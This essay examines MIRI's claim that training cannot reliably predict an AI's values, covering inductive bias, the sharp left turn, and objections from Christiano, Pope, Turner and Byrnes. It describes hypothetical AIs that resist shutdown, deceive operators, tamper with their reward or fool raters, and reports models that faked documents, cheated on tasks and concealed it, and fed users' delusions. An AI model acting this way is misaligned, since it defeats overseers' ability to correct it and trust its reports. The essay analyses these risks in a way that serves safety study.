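# MIRI's doubt that a theory of training can predict an AI's values in time

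## What MIRI claims, and what a predictive theory would have to do

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers choose the training data, the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the loss function (a measure of error), and the training method. The training method, not the developers, then adjusts the weights until the error is low. Can anyone predict from those four choices what the finished AI will want once it is far more capable than anything people have tested and acts in situations unlike its training?

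The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, doubts that a theory of training can predict an AI's values, and doubts that this will change before AIs become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It later turned to alignment, which here means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend, at least well enough that people survive. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is the argument's other main author. Since its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI has put public communication and policy ahead of research.

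Most of the reasoning is in two texts from 2022. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI hosts with a revised opening, is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Soares wrote a post on the "sharp left turn", his term for the point where an AI's capabilities start to work far outside training while its alignment does not. MIRI published *The Problem* (2024), a longer statement of its position, in December of that year and last revised it a year later. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025, and on its first anniversary Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. MIRI did not soften its position in 2026. In June, its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) repeated the call for a global halt to frontier AI development.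 In the autumn, MIRI published a further statement by Aaron Scher on the threat of extinction, and Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it.

### A program that looks for the exit

A very small program illustrates what training settles and what it leaves open. Suppose a developer wants a program that leads people out of burning buildings. The program receives two numbers for each door. The first, *e*, is 1 if the door leads outside and 0 otherwise. The second, *g*, is 1 if a green sign hangs over the door and 0 otherwise. The program gives each door the score *ae* + *bg* and walks to the door with the highest score. The weights *a* and *b* start at zero.

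In every training building, each exit has a green sign and no other door has one. The developer wants exits to score 1 and all other doors to score 0. The other doors score 0 whatever the weights are, so all the error comes from the exits, and the loss is

L = (1 − *a* − *b*)²

Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how steeply the loss changes with each weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slope is −2(1 − *a* − *b*) for both weights. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises *a* and *b* from 0 to 0.2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.36. The second step raises both weights to 0.32, and the loss falls to about 0.13. With more steps, both weights approach 0.5, where the loss is zero.

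But every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has a loss of zero. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 the program looks for exits and ignores signs, while with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 it looks for green signs and ignores exits. Both programs behave perfectly in every training building, so which one results depends on the training method, not on the data or the loss. Gradient descent always moves the two weights by the same amount, so the difference *a* − *b* keeps its starting value, which determines the solution the program reaches. An inductive bias is a tendency like this to reach one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

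Inductive bias can depend on details that look irrelevant. Suppose the camera registers green signs strongly, so that *g* is 3 under a sign instead of 1. Gradient descent from zero, with smaller steps, now ends at *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. The loss is again zero, but nine tenths of an exit's score now comes from the sign. In a building where the exit has lost its sign and a green lamp hangs over a cupboard, the exit scores 0.1 and the cupboard scores 0.9, so the program leads people into the cupboard. The developer scored the program on exits, but it steers mostly toward green light, which is its inner goal.

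It is a stretch to call two weights a "goal", but MIRI itself uses such words in a fairly minimal sense. MIRI's *The Problem* counts an AI's behaviour as goal-oriented if the AI persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, even if it has no human-like desires or emotions. The chess program Stockfish qualifies because it changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does.

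### Loss, familiar behaviour, and goals in new conditions

A theory of training could try to predict the loss, the AI's behaviour on familiar inputs, or the goals the AI will pursue once it is more capable and out of distribution (in situations unlike those in training). A theory that predicts one of these may not predict the others.

In the first version of the exit program, the loss is easy to forecast. Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining error, so after *n* steps the loss is 0.36 to the power *n*. The forecast requires only the sum of the two weights, *a* + *b*. Behaviour in familiar buildings depends on the same sum. Once it is close to 1, the program scores doors correctly wherever exits and green signs go together. Behaviour in the building with the cupboard depends on the difference *a* − *b*, which cannot be determined by measuring the loss or testing the program in familiar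 buildings. Someone could therefore forecast the loss and the behaviour in familiar buildings correctly and still be unable to predict where people will end up in the building with the cupboard.

Anyone who knows that *a* − *b* stays constant can still answer. That rule is a complete theory of the program's training dynamics, meaning how its weights and behaviour change during training and why it reaches one solution and not another. A theory that did the same for a real AI would have to predict which of the many low-loss solutions training will reach, and what that solution does where the data gave no guidance. This is far harder, because a large network has billions of weights or more and its inputs don't come with labels like "exit" and "green sign". The network forms its own internal features during training, so the theory would have to predict those as well.

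Higher capability makes the prediction even harder. A version of the program that could move signs could hang a green one over the nearest cupboard and collect most of its score there, an option it never had in training. Yudkowsky makes the general point in *AGI Ruin* that operating at a much higher level of intelligence is itself a drastic shift in distribution, because it opens up new external options and probably new internal ones.

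MIRI's doubt is about predicting these goals in new conditions. In *The Problem*, it also complains that AI companies have little ability to predict what the next generation of systems will be able to do. But its case would hold even if a theory were very successful at predicting loss and familiar behaviour. Soares expects AIs to keep improving on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and fears that this will give people a false sense of security. He doesn't see much evidence either way in the fact that a language model answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The exit program, similarly, produces good results on familiar inputs under either goal.

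This makes the doubt hard to test, and Soares himself raises the objection that the view is unfalsifiable. He replies that he is naming in advance some results that he would not count against it, and he concedes that his model has the "inconvenient property" that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. Evidence from present systems can therefore affect the argument only if it bears on how goals carry over to new conditions, and much of what developers routinely measure has no bearing on that question.

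### The limits of the claim

MIRI's claim is narrower than the title of the book suggests. According to the thesis quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. A theory that predicted the goals of trained AIs would change the condition about understanding, so the claim would no longer apply, though it would not have been refuted.

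MIRI's confidence also varies from text to text. The book predicts that everyone dies. MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. In May 2026, MIRI (2026) called catastrophe "the most likely outcome" of building superhuman AI with present methods, which, read literally, is a much weaker claim.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, to turn each artificial neuron's input into its output. Gradient descent passes a signal back through the network,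 and each layer multiplies that signal by the slope of the function. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than a quarter, so ten layers can shrink the signal to less than a millionth, ignoring the effect of the weights. The sigmoid's replacement, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope for positive numbers is 1, so the signal gets through. This idea is very simple, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects people to face superintelligence while still using the equivalent of sigmoids. He also expects them to do so on what he calls the first critical try, which is the first time anyone operates an AI able to kill everyone if it is misaligned, and after which there is no second attempt.

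Soares is, if anything, more emphatic. He writes that it is "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level, and he places this idea high on his list of least favourite misconceptions. He sees alignment as "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", which may be somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or somewhat easier because people can look into their own minds. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts. He and Yudkowsky may differ here. The LessWrong page of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* includes the remark that a breakthrough in alignment might surprise Soares less than Yudkowsky, and that some others at MIRI are much more optimistic than Soares.

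Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares asks for proof or for perfect values. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carries out some decisive engineering task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors. Soares uses the same threshold and calls the pursuit of provable safety guarantees silly. The objections that engineers never have proofs and that people disagree about values therefore do not answer MIRI.

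The low standard also makes the theorist's task easier. To keep people out of the cupboard in the first version of the exit program, the theorist needs to know only that *a* will end up larger than *b*, not their final values. Starting training with *a* larger than *b* is enough to ensure this. A theory of real training could likewise be coarse. It would have to distinguish the training runs that people survive from those they do not, and give good grounds for that prediction before anyone runs the dangerous system.

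### What MIRI states and what has to be inferred

*The Problem* says that developers grow AIs more than they design them. It concludes that they have "little ability to predict the behavior of novel systems", little ability to shape the goals of those systems robustly or precisely, and no reliable way to spot early warning signs. It expects training to produce "unpredictable proxies of the training targets", meaning goals that coincided with the target during training, as reaching a green sign might coincide with reaching an exit. Yudkowsky says that nobody has a general method for putting a particular inner property into a system or for verifying that it is there. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes AI development as closer to alchemy than to science.

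MIRI's forecast that this ignorance will last until it is too late is about alignment as a whole. In describing itself, MIRI says the problem is "not on track to be solved" before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI. It is reasonable to infer that a theory of training dynamics in particular will also come too late, but this doesn't strictly follow, because people might learn to predict an AI's values without learning to align it. A theory might arrive in time and show that every affordable way of training a superintelligence gives it lethal goals. Alignment would then be unsolved, as MIRI expects, but people would know what values to expect and would have an excellent reason to stop. Soares accepts that theory could change his mind, and the first thing he lists that might do so is "technical understanding of intelligence", which could undermine his model of the sharp left turn.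 He does not say whether an account of training dynamics would count.

MIRI also makes its own claims about training dynamics, though it doesn't call them that. Yudkowsky holds that the first solutions a real, limited search finds will score well on the loss without having the loss as their goal. MIRI writes that deep learning, like natural selection, finds minimally viable simple solutions first and builds on them bit by bit. Both are claims about inductive bias. MIRI thus claims to know enough about training to predict that an AI's goals will be wrong, but not what those goals will be.

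That is consistent, since a person can be sure that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing the winning number. But that confidence comes from knowing how many numbers there are and that the draw is fair, and the corresponding facts about training are in dispute. MIRI's argument requires that the AI goals people would survive be a small part of what training could plausibly produce, and that inductive bias not favour them. Its main evidence for both is a single case, human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

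## Why training on an objective does not settle the goal that is learned

MIRI uses human evolution to support a claim about training in general, which Yudkowsky makes in items 16, 17 and 19 of *AGI Ruin*. In item 16, he writes that training an AI on an exact loss function, however hard, does not by itself give the AI an internal representation of that function that it will pursue in new environments. The exit program shows how training can fail to do this. The formula for its loss was part of the training software, and nothing in the finished program refers to error. A large network could learn what its loss function is and even come to care about it, but it can reach a low loss without doing either.

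Item 17 is about what training can act on. Gradient descent changes the inside of the network, but each change is based on its effect on outputs that the loss function can score. Networks that differ inside can therefore have the same loss, as with the exit program. Yudkowsky adds that an AI with the wrong goal might produce good outputs to fool the people scoring it. Developers could then learn very little about its goal from its good behaviour.

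Item 19 is about what an AI's goal refers to. Developers want an AI to care about things in the world, such as whether a patient recovers, but they can give it only sense data (text or camera images, for example) and often a reward, a number that scores its actions. According to Yudkowsky, nobody knows how to use these to make the AI care about the patient instead of some fairly shallow function of the data and the reward. The difference matters because a powerful AI could control what the camera shows, or take over whatever issues the reward. He allows that an AI's goal might end up referring to the world by accident, as human goals partly do.

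### Three goals that fit the same data

Suppose a company trains a robot to keep a room clean. A camera watches the floor, and software raises a reward counter whenever the picture shows a clean floor. In 10,000 training cases, the robot cleans the room. It might do this because it wants the room to be clean, because it wants the camera to show a clean room, or because it wants the counter to go up. The company then moves the robot to a new room, where a photograph of a clean floor lies beside the camera and an unlocked keyboard controls the counter. The robot cleans if it wants a clean room, props the photograph in front of the lens if it wants the camera to show one, and types in a very large number if it wants the counter to go up.

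Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the odds between two possible goals, *G* and *H*. If *D* is the robot's behaviour in training, then

P(*G* | *D*) / P(*H* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *G*) / P(*D* | *H*)] × [P(*G*) / P(*H*)]

The left side is the odds after training. The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds before considering the behaviour. The middle fraction compares how strongly each goal predicts the behaviour. All three goals predict the same cleaning in all 10,000 cases, so this fraction is 1 and the odds after training equal the prior odds. Another million cases of the same kind would not change them.

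The data still narrow the possible goals a lot, because they rule out every goal that would have led to different behaviour in training. The table compares two imaginary training methods, each with a 90 per cent prior chance of producing some goal that the training cases would expose.

| Goal | Action in the new room | Method A: before and after the data | Method B: before and after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
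| Clean room | Cleans | 2% → 20% | 8% → 80% |
| Camera shows a clean room | Uses the photograph | 3% → 30% | 1% → 10% |
| Counter goes up | Uses the keyboard | 5% → 50% | 1% → 10% |
| Anything else | Varies | 90% → 0% | 90% → 0% |

Both methods yield a robot with a perfect record, but the chance that it will clean the new room is 20 per cent under method A and 80 per cent under method B. The difference comes entirely from the methods' priors, which are their inductive biases. Real training doesn't draw goals at random and discard the failures, and details of the data can affect which solution it reaches, as the strong green signal did in the exit program. But that dependence is also part of the inductive bias, so predicting the goal requires a theory of inductive bias.

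Developers can also add cases that separate the goals. If they leave out photographs during training and penalize the robot for using them, the camera goal is ruled out, and under method A the chance of the clean-room goal rises to two in seven, or about 29 per cent. This works only for cases that the developers think of and can stage safely. It may not work at all on an AI that understands its situation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who rejects much of *AGI Ruin*, accepts this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He writes that at some level of capability, a very wide range of motivations would lead to low-loss behaviour in training, because a low loss helps an AI keep its influence over the world.

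### What natural selection produced

Yudkowsky calls human evolution the only known case in which an outer optimization produced a general intelligence. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. That objective is simple and exact, yet people do not pursue it. MIRI's *The Problem* uses food as an example. Sweet and fatty flavours once reliably indicated good nutrition, so liking them helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. People still liked these flavours after they invented junk food, which broke the connection with healthy eating. Contraception similarly separated sex from having children.

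MIRI expects the proxies that AIs learn to be just as "brittle in the face of increasing intelligence". It concedes that deep learning is "much less random than natural selection" in how it finds configurations that work. A less random search can still settle on the first simple solution that scores well, so the AI may still not learn the intended goal. But the reduced randomness ought to make the result easier to predict.

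The evolutionary case shows that a large amount of optimization on a simple score does not always produce a mind that wants the score. Because it is one case, it is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. The proxy that a mind learns to want instead may also be predictable. An observer who knew what people's ancestors ate might well have guessed that their descendants would like sugar.

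Yudkowsky and Soares offer a better argument for unpredictability, which is that human kindness depended on accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess at how empathy arose. Our ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Because their brains were alike, one person could predict another by pretending to be them. The pretence also affected the pretender's own feelings, which they suggest is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. Gradient descent can't take this shortcut in the same way, because an AI does not start with a human-like brain and has to learn about people from scratch.

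Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings, played a part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have ended it whatever course its history had taken. They would be saddened but not shocked to find that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders.

They admit that the story about empathy is oversimplified. If it is roughly right, kindness doesn't come automatically with intelligence. It doesn't follow that people who train for kindness will fail to get it, because kindness was not the objective of natural selection.

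Today's language models also start from a huge body of human writing, which natural selection never had. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that training on this material gives AIs concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to structure what the AIs want, although an AI can know what honesty means without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares press that last point in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement. An AI can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Carlsmith's argument raises the prior probability of human-like goals, but neither he nor MIRI can say by how much.

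### Breeders and tigers

Christiano considers natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because people can shape training deliberately. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If someone bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), he expects they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities.

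A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, develops the comparison. Breeders choose the environments their animals live in, much as developers choose the text a model learns from. The writer finds dogs somewhat reassuring, since most modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted. But he or she doubts that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology would be safe, because it might replace humanity with owners who were better at loving dogs.

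A MIRI staff member, who said that Yudkowsky and Soares had not endorsed the answer, replied with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so there was little selection against a colour that stands out to human eyes. Breeders, likewise, control only the traits they check. They also start with a dog or a human, whose main traits they already know, and dog breeding still produced pugs that struggle to breathe. AI developers start with something much less familiar and don't know what their tests miss.

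In the robot example, breeding corresponds to adding cases that expose bad goals, and the tiger's colour corresponds to a difference that no case exposes. Both sides are right about that much, but they disagree about whether the checks can keep up with the AI. Christiano assumes careful breeders who understand what they are checking, but he doesn't show that AI developers will be in that position. The tiger example shows that unchecked traits can turn out strangely, but gives no reason to think that they will usually be lethal.

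### What evolution shaped, and what reward does

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects that evolution and AI training act on different things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a brain's learning process and determines what the brain finds rewarding. The brain then learns its values during a lifetime, and almost none of that learning passes to the next generation through the genes. Gradient descent acts directly on the weights, where an AI stores what it has learned. On this view, modern people are newly trained systems that learned from different experiences than their ancestors did, rather than an already trained system that met new conditions. Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them value it, whereas an AI will have a concept of human values before its training ends.

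This weakens the analogy a good deal, because it explains why humans in particular failed to value genetic fitness in a way that doesn't carry over to AIs. Yudkowsky anticipated a similar objection in *AGI Ruin*, where he complains that readers who raise it prefer data points in which no outer optimization produced a general intelligence. His complaint gives a reason to take the human case seriously, but it doesn't address the point about what evolution was able to shape.

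Pope's account also has a gap. Gradient descent acted directly on both weights of the exit program and still produced a program that followed green light. Direct access to the weights helps only where the loss differs between possible programs. Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, but admits that this isn't easy, especially when developers use a learned reward function whose exact shape they don't know.

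Another researcher, Alex Turner, thinks the whole discussion is wrong about what reward does. He compares reward to a chisel because it shapes an AI by strengthening whatever thinking led up to it. He argues that developers should ask what thinking a given reward will strengthen. They should not assume that the AI will want the reward, and they should not search for a reward that would be safe to maximize. Turner also considers human learning a better precedent than evolution, because the brain's reward system has produced human values billions of times, and people reliably come to care about things in the world, such as dogs, food and other people.

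Turner's objection does little to weaken item 16, where Yudkowsky already denies that the training score becomes the goal. Christiano agrees with both of them on this. The objection applies mainly to item 19, where Yudkowsky argues that present methods can at best aim an AI at sense data or reward. If Turner is right, developers can't reliably aim an AI even at those, but they have billions of examples of crude rewards leading to goals about the world. Those examples don't show that a designer can choose what a new kind of mind will care about. Turner still expects the main difficulty to be that training may instill the wrong values.

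### The simplest goal that fits

Some critics accept that many possible AIs would pass the same tests but deny that this makes the result unpredictable. The number of possibilities doesn't determine how likely each one is, so the robot's three possible goals need not be equally likely. Neural networks appear to have a strong bias towards simple functions. Many different settings of the weights compute the same simple function, so these settings fill a large region of low loss, which gradient descent finds easily. Singular learning theory is an attempt to make this idea mathematically exact. If the bias is strong enough, the training data may largely determine what a network does.

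This objection bears on the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", which suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to differ if developers ran the same training twice. One critic points to experiments in which separate training runs reached solutions joined by a continuous path of low loss, which suggests more regularity than that. But such a path doesn't guarantee that the solutions agree in new conditions. In the exit example, a straight line of zero loss connects the program that looks for exits with the one that looks for green signs, yet the two lead people through different doors when conditions change.

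The same critic makes a stronger point about existing systems. If training had wildly unpredictable results, it would be hard to explain why developers can make language models helpful by rewarding helpful answers. The critic adds that people can largely tell what a model will be like by looking at the text it learns from, but accepts that this will no longer work when AIs train other AIs on AI-generated data too fast for people to check.

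MIRI's supporters reply that the simplest function that fits the data may still be one that nobody wanted. Item 20 of *AGI Ruin* argues that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings as well as possible will learn the mistakes too. The robot has a similar problem, because "make the counter go up" is a much shorter description than any full account of a clean room. But a goal that is short in English may not be simple for a network that has already learned a great deal about rooms and nothing about its counter. Predicting the robot's goal from a bias towards simplicity requires knowing which goal is simpler for that network, and neither MIRI nor its critics offer a way to measure this for the goals of a powerful AI.

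## Why capabilities are said to generalize further than alignment

Even if training gives an AI roughly the goal its developers wanted, MIRI expects trouble, because it thinks the AI's skills will keep working in new conditions where its good behaviour will not. Yudkowsky argues for this in items 21 and 22 of *AGI Ruin*, which reach nearly the same conclusion, that once capabilities start to generalize, they generalize further than alignment.

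### What corrects a belief and what corrects a goal

Item 21 attributes the difference to feedback. A question such as "What's the environment really like?" has something like a single answer, and an AI with a wrong belief about it makes predictions that turn out wrong. Gradient descent can then correct the belief in a way that fits everything else the AI has learned about prediction. Goals have no such single answer, so an AI could have any of a great many goals and still keep its goal after careful reflection. Nothing in the world contradicts a goal that matches the loss on the training cases but departs from it elsewhere.

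The cleaning robot illustrates this. If it believes that its vacuum cleaner works unplugged, the floor stays dirty and the robot discovers its mistake. But if the robot wants the camera to show a clean room, it predicts that putting a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens will achieve this, and it is right. All its beliefs are correct, and experience gives it no reason to want anything else.

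The standard formula for a rational choice separates the two things. An idealized agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*. P is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes the action, and U is how much it wants that outcome. The robot needs much the same P whether it wants a clean room, a clean picture or a high counter. If a company trains it on fifty different tasks, all fifty improve P, and the improvement carries over to the fifty-first. Each task also constrains U, but only for the outcomes that came up in it. Real networks need not keep beliefs and goals apart like this, and the argument is weaker to the extent that they don't.

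In item 22, Yudkowsky also says he thinks a relatively simple structure explains why complicated thinking machines work. In his view, this is why general intelligence exists, rather than just a set of unrelated skills, and why humans could walk on the Moon. He sees no equally simple core of alignment. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise says that an inductive bias toward simplicity helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting in line with human values. On this view, the main obstacle isn't that AIs will misunderstand what their supervisors want.

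This is the less well supported of the two items, because Yudkowsky asserts, but doesn't show, that alignment has no simple core. "Defer to these people", for example, might be a simple goal for a network that already has a detailed model of people. Soares discusses a version of this idea and grants that some goals are easier to aim at because they are simpler. He replies that this doesn't explain how to aim an AI at such a goal, or how to find out what it is aiming at after its capabilities have grown.

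### The company whose tests all pass

In his post on the sharp left turn, Soares compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. He argues that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so they all push it towards good capabilities. But what the AI optimizes for is a free parameter, with no equally strong pull towards what the developers want.

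He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and other simulations. Simple training gets them to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. OpenMind teaches its AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, so that it will accept being shut down. It teaches the AI not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that it will keep its side effects small. The AI also learns to answer moral dilemmas correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

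Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works, presumably because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But the shutdown training stops working, and the AI starts wanting to avoid shutdown and to deceive the operators where that is useful.

Soares expects the new skill itself to cause this damage. An AI that is off achieves very little, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. A weak AI may never work this out and may keep following its trained habit of allowing shutdown. A more capable AI can see that the habit interferes with its goals, and Soares thinks it will abandon the habit. Yudkowsky compares the problem to training a system that has learned arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. A system that had only memorized sums could keep this exception, but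 one that really adds has a general method that always gives 444. Yudkowsky thinks the exception would almost certainly fail on new problems far from the system's training.

Item 15 of *AGI Ruin* warns that many safeguards could fail at about the same time. Yudkowsky again uses human evolution as the precedent. The break with genetic fitness came long after farming began, and it came fast, when contraception, other technology, cultural change and more self-reflection arrived together. A company whose safeguards failed this way could not repair them one at a time and learn from each repair.

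Soares says recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its intelligence to make itself smarter, is one way the sharp left turn could happen. But the turn doesn't require it, since humans are far more capable than other animals even though they can't redesign their own brains.

The OpenMind story illustrates Soares's prediction but is not evidence for it. The story assumes that the AI wants something other than obedience and has merely picked up a habit of obeying, which critics dispute. Shutdown would interfere with what such an AI wants. If training had instead made obedience part of what the AI wants, more skill would help it obey. OpenMind's tests cannot show which of these two kinds of AI the training produced.

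### Skill that gradient descent did not put there

Soares had said that all aspects of reality give a developing AI hints about how to optimize, while few give it hints about what to optimize for. Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, objected that every gradient, or correction the AI receives in training, contains small hints about both. With a perfect objective, he argued, developers could just keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares, who reports this objection, warns that he may be summarizing it poorly.

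The exit program supports his view in one respect. Suppose it has reached *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, and the developer adds a building whose exit has no green sign. The exit now scores 0.5 instead of 1. The next step of gradient descent on this building raises *a* to 0.6 and leaves *b* unchanged. Continued training on a mixture of old and new buildings takes *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, so the same corrections make the program better at finding exits and reduce the weight it gives to green light.

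Soares replies that Hebbar assumes all of an AI's cognitive gains come from training. He expects many to come from other sources, just as modern humans owe a huge share of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than their genes. An intelligence can "snowball" through such gains, becoming more capable without becoming more aligned.

If he is right, a theory of training dynamics would leave out part of what determines an AI's behaviour. A company might finish training an AI, fix its weights and set copies of it to do research for a year, with each copy reading the notes of earlier ones. By the end of the year, the notes could describe methods and opportunities that no training case included. A perfect theory of training would have predicted every weight, but the weights alone would not be enough to predict what the copies would do, because their behaviour would also depend on the notes.

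The copies wouldn't necessarily turn against the company. Notes full of facts might leave their goals unchanged and only help them pursue those goals. Developers could also test the copies while they use the notes and retrain them on the results, which would restore Hebbar's corrections. Soares's reply supports his conclusion only if the new knowledge exposes a flaw in the goals, or changes them, faster than anyone can correct the problem.

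### Culture and the human leap

The comparison with culture is disputed. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, agrees that culture explains the human leap but argues that AI will not make a similar one. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. In other species, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

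AI developers put their computing power into one large training run, rather than into billions of steps of learning that they then delete. Pope therefore sees no store of wasted learning that an AI could suddenly start to use. He does think that progress could become very fast if AIs did AI research or sought out new training data for themselves, but he expects this to be less abrupt than the human leap and to allow experiments along the way.

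Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working through such progress. He lists eight methods and eleven recent advances in capabilities, such as better optimizers and ways to store numbers in less memory, and expects that none of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the methods. He proposes testing this by picking some of the 88 pairs at random. He is more worried about AIs that refine their own training data, because a model's values come largely from its data and strange feedback loops could move those values away from human ones. The 88 pairs are weak evidence against Soares, because most of the eleven advances make training cheaper or more stable, and none gives an AI the ability to keep making discoveries on its own.

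Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of Pope's history misleading, especially the claim that everything animals learn dies with them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution at all in forecasts of AI development, arguing that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Still, if Pope is right about the mechanism, the human leap gives little reason to expect an equally sudden one in AI.

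Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, shares Pope's dislike of the evolution analogy but thinks he explains only part of human progress. People make progress by producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. Pope concentrates on the sharing, at which language models already resemble humans, while Byrnes gives more weight to the other steps. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though they received no new data. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the change to AIs that can do this in any field, and it could take a couple of years. He wrote in early 2025 that public models could not do this to any significant degree, but after nearly two years of rapid progress, that is a poor guide to today's models.

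Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional demigod, Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a way of learning and a set of innate drives, adjusts the design until people behave well in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary landscapes from their sofas. Their brains are the same as before, but they have changed their surroundings beyond anything she tested.

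Ev resembles an AI developer more than natural selection does, because she chooses the rewards and the learning method and tests the result. Her story also supports Soares's view that the sharp left turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement. But she stayed away for 100,000 years, while AI developers can keep watching their systems.

That difference matters for the opposite thesis, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Byrnes attributes this thesis to Pope and to Beren Millidge, who defended it in a 2024 post. People generally find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, is against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one. An AI that had learned human preferences could likewise apply them to things nobody can do yet, and ask when it was unsure.

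The two theses are less opposed than they sound. Millidge and Pope may be right that a preference an AI holds firmly can extend far beyond its present skills, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI will hold it firmly while its ideas and options keep changing. Byrnes thinks much depends on how closely people stay involved, because if they look at each discovery as it comes, they can say what they want done with it. He doubts that they will stay involved for long and leans towards pessimism. He does not expect an AI's good motives to survive by default, but he does not think their survival is hopeless. A useful prediction of an AI's behaviour would therefore have to cover how people use it, since the same weights could be safe in an assistant and dangerous in an AI that works unsupervised for years.

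### What good behaviour shows

Current AIs usually do what people ask. Soares compares chimps with squirrels to explain why the AIs' good answers to moral questions do not reassure him. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that is no reason to expect a chimp with enhanced intelligence to be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive and eat purely for genetic fitness.

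In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares look at how existing models behave in unusual conditions, because an AI with strange drives would also be helpful in typical ones. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faked legal documents and left itself secret notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologized when a user caught it, and then cheated in places that were harder to spot. ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of vulnerable users, although language models readily say that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares take these cases as signs of "weird, alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness. They admit that ChatGPT may instead lose track of what it knows during a very long conversation, and that lessons from language models may not transfer to a superintelligence.

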